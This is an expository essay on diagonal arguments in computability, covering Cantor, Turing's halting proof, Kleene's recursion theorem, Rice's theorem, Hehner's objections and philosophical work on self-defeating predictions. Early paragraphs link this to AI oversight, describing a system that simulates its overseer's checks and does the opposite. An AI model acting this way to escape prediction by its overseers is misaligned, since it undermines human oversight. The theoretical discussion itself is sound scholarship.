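# Why no program can predict or interpret every program of its own kind: diagonal arguments and their limits

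## Programs, codes and tables: what the argument needs

A diagonal argument is a proof that takes a list or method claimed to cover every object of a certain kind and uses it to construct an object that it misses. Georg Cantor gave the best-known example in *On an elementary question in set theory* (1891), where he used it to compare the sizes of infinite sets. Logicians later applied the technique to computer programs, where it bears on whether one program can predict what every other program will do.

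Suppose a program F reads the text of another program and returns 0 or 1 as a forecast of the digit that program will print. A second program, D, contains a complete copy of F. D runs this copy on D's own text and prints the digit that F did not return, so F's forecast for D is wrong. Adding a special rule for D to F would correct that forecast, but the amended F would be wrong about a new program built from it in the same way.

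Vladimir_Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, calls this move a "diagonal step", in which an agent simulates a predictor and acts contrary to whatever the predictor concludes about the agent. To do this, the agent must know the predictor in enough detail to simulate it and have enough computing power to finish the simulation. In the case of F and D, D also needs access to its own text (most simply, by receiving it as input), F has to return an answer rather than run forever, and the copy of F inside D has to return the same digit as the original.

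This matters to people who study AI oversight because an overseer, a person or program that tries to establish what an AI system will do, may face a system that can run or imitate the overseer's own checks. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that a team at the AI company Anthropic long aimed at "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models" before it turned to nearer-term safety work. A proof that complete models of some systems are impossible would bear on how fully such an aim can be achieved.

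### Codes and interpreters

For F to take D as input, D must be in a form that a program can read. A source file already is, since it is a string of characters. Before electronic computers existed, Alan Turing defined simple abstract machines in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936) and showed how to encode each one as a whole number.

A Turing machine has a finite number of internal states and a tape of squares, which it reads one at a time. Its program is a list of instructions, each with five parts: the present state, the symbol on the square, the symbol to print, the move, and the next state. Turing's first example prints 0 and 1 alternately forever and takes four instructions. Under the first, a machine in state 1 on a blank square prints 0, moves right and goes to state 2. Turing writes a state as D followed by as many As as the state's number,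 and a symbol as D followed by Cs (none for a blank, one for 0, two for 1). The first instruction becomes DADDCRDAA, where R means a move to the right. Replacing A, C, D and R with 1, 2, 3 and 5 gives 313325311. With a 7 after each instruction, the whole program is the number 31332531173113353111731113322531111731111335317.

That number is the program's code, which Turing called its "description number". Anyone who has the code can recover every instruction from it. A program's behaviour does not determine its code, because many codes can share one behaviour. For example, Turing adds an instruction that the machine never uses and gets a different number for a machine that prints the same digits.

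Once programs have codes, other programs can work on them. An interpreter is a program that takes a program's code and an input and returns what that program would return. Turing's paper describes one in detail, the "universal computing machine". Its tape begins with the code of the machine it imitates, followed by a running record of that machine's tape, position and state. In each cycle, the universal machine looks up the instruction that matches the latest state and symbol, then writes the next record with the changes that instruction requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, this is possible because the program and the record are written in the same letters, so the machine can compare and copy both as text.

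### Programs that may never answer

An interpreter that runs another program step by step will run for ever if that program does. For example, a program might take a whole number n and try 0, 1, 2 and so on until it finds a number whose square is n. On input 9 it halts with the answer 3, but on input 10 it never halts. This is a partial program, one that may run for ever on some inputs. A total program, such as one that doubles n, halts with an answer on every input.

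Total and partial programs go by other names in the literature. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, call a program "well-behaved" if it halts on every input. Turing's 1936 terms can mislead a modern reader, because his machines start from a blank tape and are meant to print digits forever. He calls a machine "circle-free" if it prints infinitely many digits and "circular" if it prints only finitely many, even if it keeps moving. The program that takes n and returns a machine's nth digit is total if the machine is circle-free and partial if the machine is circular, since a circular machine has no nth digit once n is large enough.

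*Why Can't a Program Tell Whether Another Program Stops?*, a teaching page from East Carolina University, starts with the obvious way to find out whether a program halts, which is to run it and answer yes when it stops. A yes is always correct, but the method can never answer no, because a program that has run for a year may stop a second later. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a language model trained on step-by-step records of running programs, mentions a second obstacle: showing that a program halts on all inputs by running it would require trying every input in turn, which is not feasible.

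A predictor is a program that says what another program will do. It need not run the other program, and it may forecast only some feature of the behaviour, such as whether the program halts. Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, tested large language models as predictors. They took 2,328 C programs from a 2025 competition for software-checking tools and asked of each whether it halts on all possible inputs. A model could answer yes, no or "unknown". The competition awards 2 points for a correct "halts", deducts 32 for a wrong one and gives 0 for "unknown". In the more cautious of two set-ups, the researchers drew ten answers per program and recorded "unknown" whenever the yes and no answers conflicted. With this set-up, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have come second and third in the competition, behind a specialised tool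 called PROTON.

When GPT-5 correctly forecast that a program could run for ever, its description of the endless run passed an automatic checker only 41 per cent of the time. An interpreter could not have made these forecasts, because it would never finish executing an endless run. These results don't contradict the argument about F and D, because the competition's programs are ordinary test cases and samples of real software, and none of them contains a copy of GPT-5 to consult about its own behaviour.

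Allowing F to answer "unknown" changes that case slightly. Panigrahy and Sharan count a system as accurate if it is right whenever it gives a definite answer, however often it abstains. If F returns "unknown" for D, and D is written to print 0 in that event, then F has made no false prediction, but it has not predicted D's output either.

The word "every" in the opening question must also refer to a class, meaning a specified set of programs, such as all total programs or all programs that finish within a million steps. D is a counterexample to F only if D belongs to the class that F is supposed to cover. D does everything F does and then a little more, so if F uses nearly all of the million steps, D can exceed the limit and fall outside the class, in which case it doesn't show that F fails.

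### Cantor's table

Nine digits are enough to show the mechanism. Peregrin (2017), in *Diagonal Arguments*, uses this square of 0s and 1s, here with the diagonal in bold:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | **0** | 0 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | **1** | 0 |
| Row 3 | 1 | 0 | **0** |

Peregrin looks for a missing column, and the same steps find a missing row. The diagonal reads 0, 1, 0, and swapping each digit for the other gives 1, 0, 1. This cannot be row 1, which has 0 in first place, row 2, which has 1 in second place, or row 3, which has 0 in third place. One could also find a missing row in such a small table just by looking (0, 0, 0 is another), but this method uses only the diagonal and works for a table of any size.

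Now add the missing row. The table has four rows and three columns, so it needs a fourth column to be square again, and every row needs a fourth digit. The choice of digits does not matter. Here is one:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | **0** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 1 | **1** | 0 | 1 |
| Row 3 | 1 | 0 | **0** | 1 |
| Row 4 (added) | 1 | 0 | 1 | **0** |

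The diagonal is now 0, 1, 0, 0, and the swapped diagonal is 1, 0, 1, 1. It matches the added row in the first three places and differs in the fourth. If the added row had ended in 1, the new missing row would have ended in 0. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (Higuchi, 2026) gives the general reason a larger table does not help: every new row adds a diagonal entry, and the new swapped diagonal differs from the row at that entry.

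The argument needs a square table. A table with eight rows and three columns can list all eight possible rows of three binary digits. Its diagonal ends at the third row, so the swapped diagonal is guaranteed to differ only from rows 1 to 3. If the table lists all eight, the swapped diagonal is one of rows 4 to 8.

Cantor's rows are infinitely long and use the letters m and w. Given any sequence of such rows, E₁, E₂, E₃ and so on, Cantor defines a row E₀ whose nth letter is w if the nth letter of Eₙ is m, and m if the nth letter of Eₙ is w. If E₀ were the same as some row Eₖ, the two would have the same kth letter, which the definition of E₀ rules out. So no sequence of rows contains all the possible rows. Putting E₀ at the head of the sequence makes a new sequence, and the same construction gives a row missing from that one.

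Cantor then makes the argument without the list. Let φ(x, z) be a function of two variables whose values are 0 and 1, so that each fixed z picks out one function of x. Let g be a function that differs from φ(x, x) at every x. No z₀ can pick out g, because g(x) and φ(x, z₀) differ at x = z₀. In Cantor's example, x and z range over all the real numbers from 0 to 1, which no one can arrange in a sequence. The argument therefore needs the same objects to label the rows and the columns, but it does not need the rows to be countable.

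In an essay for programmers, Bartosz Milewski presents the argument as a job interview. The candidate submits a program that is supposed to generate every infinite sequence of true and false. Using Cantor's method, the examiner finds a missing sequence by running that program, taking the diagonal of its output and negating it, rather than trying a few sequences and hoping one is missing. D uses F in much the same way, so it makes no difference how well F is written.

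### Fixed points

The swap of 0 and 1 did the work in these tables, and most other functions would have failed. A fixed point of a function is a value that the function leaves unchanged. Four functions take a 0 or a 1 and return a 0 or a 1:

| Function | Result on 0 | Result on 1 | Fixed points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave as it is | 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
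| Swap | 1 | 0 | none |

Applying "always 1" to the diagonal of the three-by-three table gives 1, 1, 1. This differs from rows 1 and 3, whose diagonal entries are 0, but it matches row 2 on the diagonal, where the entry is already 1. The row 1, 1, 1 isn't in this table, but the method doesn't guarantee that. If row 2 had been 1, 1, 1, the result would have been the same as row 2.

The argument therefore needs a non-fixed-point function, one that changes every value. If the cells hold whole numbers, adding 1 will do. As Peregrin notes, a table with more than two possible values has many flipped diagonals, any of which works. With one possible value there is no such function, and every possible row is trivially in the table. Higuchi proves that this is the only exception among ordinary tables of this kind. The result follows from the set version of Lawvere's 1969 theorem, which states the common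 form of diagonal arguments.

For programs that answer 0 or 1, codes label both the rows and the columns of the table. The cell in row a and column x holds what the program with code a returns on input x. A code is a number or a string and can itself be an input, so the table has a diagonal, made up of the cells in which a program receives its own code, as D did. Every cell contains a digit if all the programs are total. When some are partial, Peregrin leaves a cell empty wherever a machine does not stop, and that cell has no digit to swap.

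Cantor's argument shows that the swapped diagonal of a full table matches no row, but it doesn't settle whether a program could compute the swapped diagonal, which would require access to the diagonal entries. An interpreter for the whole class would supply them. A program that ran the interpreter on the diagonal and swapped each answer (an anti-interpreter, though the name is not standard) would then compute the row that the table lacks.

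## 1936 to 1953: no total program interprets all total programs

Suppose someone offers a total program u as an interpreter for the class of all total programs, so that u(e, x) should equal what program e returns on input x. Codes and inputs are whole numbers, and u returns some number even when e is the code of a partial program or of no program at all. The anti-interpreter for u is a program d that takes a number x, runs u on the pair (x, x) and adds 1 to the result. The proof that u fails takes six lines:

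1. By construction, d(x) = u(x, x) + 1 for every x.
2. Since u always halts, d always halts too. So d is a total program, and u should interpret it.
3. Like every program, d has a code. Call it k.
4. If u interprets d correctly, then u(k, x) = d(x) for every x, and in particular u(k, k) = d(k).
5. Line 1 with x = k gives d(k) = u(k, k) + 1.
6. No number equals itself plus 1, so u(k, k) and d(k) are different, and u is wrong about what program k returns on input k.

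Ding and Zhang (2024) give a compact form of this proof in *The Normalization Barrier Revisited*. For programs that return only 0 or 1, Higuchi replaces u(x, x) + 1 with 1 − u(x, x), which swaps 0 and 1.

Ding and Zhang assume that u is a correct interpreter, reach a contradiction, and conclude that no total program interprets all total programs. But the construction of d doesn't depend on that assumption. For any total program u, it produces a specific program and a specific input on which u gives the wrong answer. This constructive reading is more informative than the proof by contradiction, and it immediately implies that no total interpreter exists. A short program could carry out the construction by taking the code of u, adding instructions for copying x and adding 1, and returning k.

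For example, suppose u runs program e on input x for up to a million steps, returns the answer if there is one by then, and otherwise returns 0. This u is correct for every run that ends within a million steps. The run of d on k takes longer, because d has to run u on (k, k), and u then simulates d's own run on k step by step. If that run ended after T steps, with T no more than a million, u would need at least T steps to simulate it, and d would need at least one more to add 1. The run would then take more than T steps, which is a contradiction. So u reaches its limit of a million steps and returns 0, and d returns 1.

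Every total u fails on infinitely many inputs, because adding unused instructions to d produces infinitely many codes for it, and the comparison in lines 4 to 6 applies to each code.

### Classes in which every program halts

Line 2 is where the proof depends on the choice of class, and a smaller class shows what this involves. Primitive recursive programs work on the whole numbers from 0 upwards. The simplest ones return 0, add 1 to their input, or pick out one of several inputs. There are two ways to build others. Composition passes the results of some programs to another program. Primitive recursion calculates h(n, y) by counting from 0 up to n, using two programs f and g that are already in the class:

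h(0, y) = f(y)

h(n + 1, y) = g(n, h(n, y), y)

To add n and y, let f return y and let g add 1 to the previous value. The calculation of 2 + 3 then goes 3, 4, 5. Repeating addition in the same way gives multiplication. In a modern programming language, programs built this way are those in which the number of rounds of each loop is fixed before the loop starts.

Every primitive recursive program halts, and checking a code against these rules shows whether it describes one. So a total program can interpret them all by reading each definition and carrying out its steps. But this interpreter is not primitive recursive. If it were, we could use composition to build a primitive recursive program that copies x, runs the interpreter on (x, x) and adds 1. That program would have a code k, and the interpreter would give the wrong output for it on input k.

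For the general version, let C be a class of total programs that can take one another's codes as inputs. Suppose C is closed, meaning that whenever a two-input program u is in C, so is the program that takes x, runs u on (x, x) and applies some function with no fixed point to the result. Then no program in C interprets every program in C. The proof is the same six lines, with "in C" in place of "total" in line 2.

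Ding and Zhang state the condition as the ability to express computations like "+1". The construction also uses x as both a code and an input, which is not possible in some languages with typed codes. In a class with a time limit, the constructed program d may exceed the limit.

*Generalizations of Rice's Theorem, Applicable to Executable and Non-Executable Formalisms*, by Huizing, Kuiper and Verhoeff, describes a language, L1, that is far too weak for most practical work but still meets the condition. Its programs store pieces of text, join them, compare them, pair them and choose between two instructions with "if" and "else". L1 has no loops, so every program halts. If an L1 program u interpreted all L1 programs, another L1 program could pair its input with a copy of that input, run u's instructions on the pair and add a letter to the end of the answer. Given its own text as input, this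 program would output u's answer for that same case plus a letter, so u would be wrong about it. The impossibility therefore has little to do with how powerful a language is.

### Why the universal machine is not a counterexample

Turing's universal machine, U, interprets every program, including all the total ones. This does not contradict the theorem, because U is a partial program. Let d(x) = U(x, x) + 1, and let k be the code of d. To calculate d(k), d runs U on (k, k). U then simulates program k on input k, which is the same calculation again, so the simulation never ends and d never gets as far as adding 1.

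Arithmetic also shows that U runs forever on (k, k). If U(k, k) were some number v, then d(k) would be v + 1, and since U interprets d correctly, v would have to equal v + 1. So d runs forever on k too, and U is still correct because the two programs behave alike. If "runs forever" counts as an outcome alongside the numbers, then adding 1 changes every number but leaves that outcome unchanged, so the function that adds 1 now has a fixed point.

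No program can make U total by filling in its gaps, even with arbitrary numbers. The filled-in version would return U's answer wherever U has one and some number everywhere else, so it would always halt. Since a total program has no gaps in its row of the table, it would also return the right answer for every total program on every input, and the theorem rules out a program that does both.

Each computable sequence of 0s and 1s has a machine that prints it, and each machine has a number, so a complete list of the sequences exists, ordered by those numbers. Turing discusses an argument that wrongly concludes there is no such list. The argument takes β to be the swapped diagonal of the list, which Cantor's argument shows is missing from it. If β were computable, the list would be incomplete. Turing locates the error in the assumption that β is computable. To calculate β, a machine would have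 to pick out the codes of the machines that print infinitely many digits. Turing proves that no machine can do this, so no program can produce the list.

Kurt Gödel discussed this feature of computability at a conference in Princeton in 1946, comparing it with provability (*Collected Works Volume II*, 1989). Thinking about any formal system of proof leads to new axioms that are just as evident as the original ones, so no single system captures everything provable. With computability, "the diagonal procedure does not lead outside the defined notion", which Gödel called "a kind of miracle". Diagonalising over the primitive recursive programs produces a program that is not primitive recursive, but diagonalising over all partial programs with U produces another partial program, which U can already interpret.

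### The halting problem

The theorem about interpreters implies the best-known result in this area, that no total program can decide whether any given program halts on any input. Suppose a total program h could do this, returning 1 if program e halts on x and 0 if it runs forever. Then we could build an interpreter that first runs h on (e, x). If h returns 1, the interpreter runs U on (e, x) and returns the result; otherwise it returns 0. This interpreter would be total, because it runs U only when U would halt, and it would be correct for every total program. The theorem shows that no such interpreter exists, so h doesn't exist either.

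This proof assumes a perfect predictor of halting. Hehner (2015), in *the Halting Collection*, sets out ten versions of the halting proof, one of which starts from an arbitrary program P instead. For programs that take an input, it goes as follows. Let c be a program that takes a code n and runs P to find out whether program n halts on input n. If P returns "halts", c goes into an endless loop. If P returns "runs forever", c halts. Now run c on its own code:

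| P's answer about c | What c does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Halts" | Runs forever | P is wrong |
| "Runs forever" | Halts | P is wrong |
| None, because P never halts | Runs forever, waiting for P | P gives no answer |

A predictor that never makes a mistake must therefore fall under the last row. Anyone who has shown that P never makes a mistake can conclude that c runs forever on its own code, even though P never returns that answer.

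Turing's 1936 proof is less direct and concerns whether a machine is circle-free, meaning that it prints infinitely many digits. Suppose a tester could decide this from a machine's code. Turing describes a machine H that applies the tester to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. When H finds the rth code that belongs to a circle-free machine, it calculates the first r digits of that machine's sequence and prints the rth. Each of these tasks ends, so H is circle-free. H eventually reaches its own code, K, which the tester must classify as circle-free. To print its next digit, H must then calculate the first r digits of its own sequence, including that next digit. This calculation never ends, so H is not circle-free, which is a contradiction.

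H copies digits from the diagonal without swapping them, so the contradiction comes entirely from the endless calculation. Turing knew of a shorter proof that swaps the digits and considered it perfectly sound, but he thought it might leave readers feeling that "there must be something wrong".

Turing then shows that no machine can decide whether a given machine M ever prints a 0. Suppose a machine R could. Let M₁ print the same symbols as M, but with a different mark in place of the first 0. Let M₂ do the same for the first two 0s, and so on. Another machine, G, applies R to M, M₁, M₂ and so on in turn, and prints a 0 whenever R determines that one of them never does. If M prints infinitely many 0s, so does every machine in the series, and G never prints a 0. If M prints only finitely many, say seven, then M₇ prints none, and G prints a 0. Applying R to G would therefore show whether M prints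 infinitely many 0s. The same method works for 1s, and the two results together would determine whether M is circle-free, which no machine can decide in general. Turing uses this result to show that no general method can decide whether a formula of first-order logic is provable.

### How a program obtains its own code

In the halting proof, c is wrongly predicted only when it receives its own code as input. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, published in 1938, removes the need for this. It applies to any total program f that turns codes into codes, for example by adding an instruction to the program it receives. For every such f, there is a code e such that, on each input, programs e and f(e) either return the same answer or both run forever.

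Higuchi gives the following proof. Let q be a program that takes a number x and writes the code of this program: "On input z, run program x on input x. If that returns a number v, run program v on z." Since q only writes these instructions without running them, it always halts. Let b be the code of the program that takes x and returns f(q(x)). This program is total because f and q are. Let e = q(b).

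By the definition of q, program e first runs program b on input b, which returns f(q(b)), or f(e). Program e then runs program f(e) on z. So program e does whatever program f(e) does, as the theorem states.

The theorem gives a program access to its own code as follows. Take any task that involves a number e as well as the input z, and let f(e) be the code of a program that performs the task with e built in. The theorem provides an e for which program e performs the task using its own code. If the task is to return e, program e returns its own code. If the task is to run a predictor on e and then do the opposite of what it predicts, program e does so without being given its code as input.

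The codes e and f(e) can be different numbers. If f adds 1 to every code, it leaves no code unchanged, but some two neighbouring codes still have programs that behave alike. If f(e) is instead the code of a program that runs program e and adds 1 to its answer, the theorem gives a program whose output matches its own output plus 1. This program runs forever on every input, because no number equals itself plus 1.

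An instruction in ordinary text can also produce a copy of itself, as in this example, which Hehner credits to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine: Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:". The quoted part is both material to print and a description of the rest. Huizing and colleagues describe the same method in JavaScript, where a program contains an encoded blueprint of itself and uses it to reconstruct its complete listing.

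### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no total program can decide, for all programs, any nontrivial property of their behaviour. Halting on a given input is one such property. Others are whether a program ever returns 7 and whether it returns the same answer on two particular inputs. A property is trivial if every program has it or if none does, so a program that always gives the same answer can decide it.

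Kleene's theorem makes the proof short. Suppose r is a total program that returns "yes" or "no" for any code. Let p be a program that has the property and q one that lacks it. Let c be a program that obtains its own code and runs r on it. If r returns "yes", c then behaves exactly like q, and so lacks the property. If r returns "no", c behaves exactly like p, and so has it. Either way, r is wrong about c. Huizing and colleagues point out that halting appears nowhere in this argument, although textbooks usually derive Rice's theorem from the halting problem.

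Higuchi uses the textbook argument to show that no total program can recognise the programs that return 0 on every input. Given a program e and an input x, one can write a new program that ignores its own input, runs e on x, and returns 0 if that run ends. The new program always returns 0 if e halts on x, and never returns anything otherwise. A total program that could recognise the programs that always return 0 would therefore solve the halting problem.

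Rice's theorem covers properties of what a program does, so two programs with the same behaviour must both have the property or both lack it. It does not apply to properties of the text, such as whether the source file contains a certain character. The theorem rules out a single total program that correctly answers, for every program, whether it has the property. It does not make the answer for any one program unknowable. For each program, either "yes" or "no" is correct, and some very simple program returns that word.

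### Hehner's objection

Eric Hehner, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, has argued for years that these proofs establish less than people think. He originally argued that the halting function is ill-defined, because the same contradiction appears when one replaces programs with specifications, which describe a result without saying how to compute it. In *Halting Still Standing* (2010), Huizing, Kuiper and Verhoeff reply that this argument assumes, without proof, that a certain self-referring equation has a solution. In their work on Rice's theorem, they add that the halting function for specifications can be well defined even though no specification in the same language expresses it.

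Hehner (2016) later objected, in *Diagonalize Then Reduce*, that the usual proofs show that no program in a language L can decide halting for all L programs, but leave open whether a program in a second language, M, could. *Epimenides, Gödel, Turing* (Hehner 2020) develops the idea with Pascal as L and Python as M. The Pascal program that contradicts a halting predictor has to call that predictor, and Pascal programs can't call Python programs, so in Hehner's view a Python predictor would avoid the contradiction.

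Hehner supports this with a question: "Can any Pascal program correctly answer 'no' to this question?" If a Pascal program prints "no", its answer would be correct only if no Pascal program could correctly print "no", which is a contradiction. If it prints "yes", its answer would be correct only if some other Pascal program could correctly print "no", which is impossible for the same reason. The correct answer is therefore "no", and a Python program can print it. He calls a task "subjective" if what counts as doing it correctly depends on who or what does it, and suggests that deciding whether Pascal programs halt is subjective in this sense.

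We can test the objection by translating the Python program into Pascal. Suppose a Python program C correctly decides, for every Pascal program, whether it halts. Let B be a Pascal translation of C that returns the same answer as C for every text. Now write a Pascal program, which Hehner calls "twist", that runs B on twist's own text and does the opposite of what B returns. If C returns "halts" for twist, so does B, and twist runs forever. If C returns "runs forever", so does B, and twist halts. In both cases C is wrong about a Pascal program. Twist never calls C, and doesn't need to, because B returns the same answers.

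Hehner gives two replies to this argument. One is that translation may change the answers, so that perhaps C correctly reports that twist halts, while B incorrectly reports that it runs forever. Hehner makes a similar suggestion in *Objective and Subjective Specifications* (2018), that a predictor might be right on one computer and wrong after someone moves it to an identical computer with no connection to the first.

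But a Pascal program can imitate C one instruction at a time, as the universal machine does, and return whatever C returns. If an instruction in C checks which language it is running in, the imitation can always supply the answer "Python", and it can handle a check for which computer it is on in the same way. The two outputs then cannot differ.

Hehner added the other reply to the 2016 paper after a friend raised the translation argument. He accepts that B returns the same answers as C but says that B still does not compute what C computes, just as "no" is correct from a Python program and incorrect from a Pascal program. The comparison fails because whether twist halts depends only on the text of twist, including its copy of B. If B and C both return "halts" for that text, either both are right or both are wrong. The question about Pascal programs, by contrast, is about the programs that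 answer it, so whether an answer is correct can depend on which program gives it.

On a web page called *the Halting Problem*, Hehner acknowledges that his position contradicts the universally accepted one and invites readers to show where his argument fails. The 2020 paper calls his inability to see any inconsistency in a Python solution a "weak reason" for this position.

Still, Hehner is right that the halting proof refers to a particular language, and a second language sometimes helps. Huizing and colleagues extend their loop-free language L1 to a language L2 by adding a single instruction that never finishes. L2 meets the conditions of their theorem, so no L2 program can decide whether every L2 program halts. A program in L3, which has ordinary loops, can. It replaces each never-ending instruction with one that records "NO", runs the altered program, which is now certain to end, and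 checks whether it recorded a "NO". This L3 program can't be translated into L2, because the translation would be an L2 program that decides halting for L2. Pascal and Python can each imitate the other, so a program in one can't decide halting for the other.

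## 1950 to 2006: predictors and the systems that defy them

Predictors can also forecast physical systems. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace claimed that an intelligence that knew the position of every particle and all the forces at work could calculate the entire future. In *Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics* (1950), the philosopher of science Karl Popper instead considered a calculating machine inside the world it predicts. He argued that it could not fully predict its own future, even in a deterministic world, where the laws and the present state allow only one future.

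One of Popper's arguments is that a machine needs a record of its present state to predict itself, but writing the record changes that state. A program can avoid this problem by obtaining its own code, as Kleene's recursion theorem allows, and simulating itself from the start. But the simulation can't run ahead of the program, because simulating each step takes at least one step.

Popper also used Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which a consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. According to Takács, Popper derived the impossibility of self-prediction from this theorem. Popper asked whether a machine can predict if it will later be able to tell that the information it then holds is consistent. This argument is easier to avoid, because an engineer could build a machine that answers every mathematical question with an error message, and its response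 would be easy to predict.

A machine can correctly predict some of its own behavior. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael (2019) imagines asking a machine what answer it is about to display, and whatever it displays is correct. It is therefore too broad to say, without qualification, that no calculator can predict its own future. A London Review of Books review of Popper's later book *The Open Universe* calls that view reasonable.

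### A person who learns the forecast

The philosopher Michael Scriven moved the problem from machines that predict themselves to people who defy a forecast. *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (Scriven, 1965) starts with forecasts that prove false because they are published, such as an election forecast that changes how people vote. A forecaster can prevent this by keeping the forecast secret, but Scriven asks what happens if the subject can work it out without hearing it.

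In Scriven's set-up, a predictor P has some information and must infer from it which of two or more options a chooser C will take. There are three conditions:

- C is able to take any of the options, and takes the one it values most.
- Surprising P is worth more to C than any difference between the options. If going left is worth 5 to C and going right is worth 3, a surprise must be worth more than 2.
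- C knows what information P has and can work out everything that follows from it before having to choose.

If the information correctly implied that C would go left, C would work this out, realise that P would predict left, and go right. The implication would then be incorrect, and the same reasoning applies to every other option. Scriven concludes that P's information either implies no particular choice or contains an error. Keeping the forecast secret doesn't help P, because C can work it out without hearing it.

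P would still be wrong if it worked out what C will do and then predicted the opposite, because C would compute that reversal too. However many times P reverses its prediction, C does the opposite of the final one.

An onlooker who knows P's forecast might still predict C. Scriven answers that C can try to surprise the onlooker too, but someone with n options can falsify at most n − 1 different forecasts at once. Likewise, a program that prints a single binary digit cannot contradict two predictors that disagree, because one of them must be right.

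Scriven also considers the objection that if P really knew everything about C, C would have to do what P predicted. He replies with an experiment on himself, in which someone announces a guess about whether he will turn his head left or right, and he turns the other way. Each guess has an even chance of matching the forecast of an all-knowing predictor, so after ten rounds the chance that none of them matched is 1 in 1,024. This is good evidence that a person can act against any announced forecast, and Scriven points out that programming a computer to do so is simple. But the experiment doesn't show that C could have worked out the forecast unaided and in time.

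### Whether both sides can finish

Lewis and Richardson's 1966 reply, *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, addresses that gap. Scriven's third condition gives C enough calculating power to duplicate P's work. But P also needs enough to finish, since a predictor that runs out of time has failed for an ordinary reason. Lewis and Richardson call the assumption that both can finish against each other the "Compatibility Premise". They see no reason to accept it, because how much P must calculate depends on how much C calculates, and vice versa.

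The difficulty is clearest if P and C each work by simulating the other step by step. Suppose P finishes after p steps and C after c steps. P has to simulate all of C's steps before giving a forecast, so p is larger than c. C has to simulate all of P's steps before choosing, so c is larger than p. These requirements contradict each other, so P and C can't both finish. If only P finishes before the deadline, C doesn't get the forecast in time and P can be right. If P doesn't finish, it has to guess.

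Removing C's deadline does not make the argument work. If C can calculate for as long as necessary, so can P. If either finished, the other could eventually finish too, and the Compatibility Premise would be true. So if the premise is false, both must calculate forever. The same thing happened when Turing's universal machine had to simulate a program that was waiting for the universal machine's answer. Lewis and Richardson do not accept that endless calculation is possible, even in principle.

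They accept that for any predictor there could be a chooser who defeats it, but they deny that Scriven has shown that a single chooser could defeat every possible predictor. The proofs about programs support the same distinction. Every total predictor is wrong about some program built from it, but another predictor can be right about that program.

Lewis and Richardson think that Scriven wanted the stronger claim, but his defence of the word "essential" fits the weaker one better. He compares his result to Gödel's theorem, which shows that each system of a certain kind has its own unprovable formula, not that one formula is unprovable in every system. In the same way, he says, each increase in knowledge about a person makes some predictions possible and creates new impossible ones.

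### How the forecast reaches its subject

Ismael's version of the puzzle doesn't depend on how fast the predictor P can compute. A box has a red light and a green light. It flashes red when someone enters the forecast "green", and green when someone enters "red". P must enter its forecast before the box flashes, and either forecast will be wrong even if P has unlimited time and computing power.

P can predict the box correctly every time if it has the input someone else will enter and its own forecast never reaches the box. It fails when its forecast is one of the causes of the flash. P must then work out its own forecast in order to predict the box, and any forecast it makes will be false.

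Ismael argues that the box does not refute determinism. Under determinism, the complete state of the world fixes the future, but no predictor inside the world can know that state. Nothing travels faster than light, so an event here one second from now can depend on events up to 300,000 kilometres away that no one here can yet detect. This limit matters less for computer programs, because someone may have a program's complete code and input, but a forecast can still affect the program it describes.

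Syrakos (2024), in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, thinks the puzzle shows only the obvious fact that no one can make a prediction while acting to disprove it. That is fair for Ismael's box, where P itself enters the forecast. It is less obvious for Scriven's chooser, or for D, the program in the opening example that contains a copy of its predictor F, because neither receives anything from the predictor.

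All of these arguments require the forecast to reach the system while it can still affect what the system does. Someone can reveal the forecast, as with the box, or the system can work it out, as C and D do, if it knows enough about the predictor and has enough time. These arguments don't show that a system is hard to predict if it neither receives the forecast nor can work it out, though it may be hard to predict for other reasons.

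The system must also react in a way that makes every possible forecast false. The economist Herbert Simon showed that a pollster can sometimes publish an exact and accurate forecast even though voters react to it. Suppose a candidate's share of the vote, in percentage points, will be 72 minus a fifth of the share the pollster announces. Announcing 65 per cent produces a result of 59 per cent, but announcing 60 per cent produces exactly 60, because 60 is a fixed point of the reaction.

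Scriven replies that voters don't always react so smoothly. Some of a candidate's supporters might switch sides as soon as a forecast shows the candidate winning. If the candidate gets 52 per cent after any forecast of 50 or less, and 48 per cent after any higher forecast, no announcement can be accurate. The reaction has no fixed point because it changes suddenly at 50 per cent.

### Putnam's argument about learning

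A predictor that doesn't have its subject's code can still look for patterns in what the subject has done so far. In the simplest case, it sees the first few digits of a sequence of 0s and 1s and predicts the next one. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had hoped to define a "degree of confirmation", the probability that a body of evidence gives a hypothesis. Hilary Putnam argued in 1963 that no such definition could capture everything scientists can learn from data.

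*Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018) sets out the two conditions that Putnam placed on a definition of the next digit's probabilities. If the digits follow any computable pattern, the probability of the correct next digit must eventually rise above one half and stay there. The probabilities must also be computable. To show that no definition meets both conditions, Putnam used the definition itself to construct a computable sequence. Each digit in the sequence is 0 if the definition gives 1 a probability of more than one half at that position, and 1 otherwise.

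An old rule from Laplace makes this easy to do by hand. To find the probability of a 1, add 1 to the number of 1s so far, and divide by the number of digits so far plus 2. The first five digits are:

| Position | Digits so far | Probability of a 1 | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1, 0, 1 | 3/5 | 0 |
| 5 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

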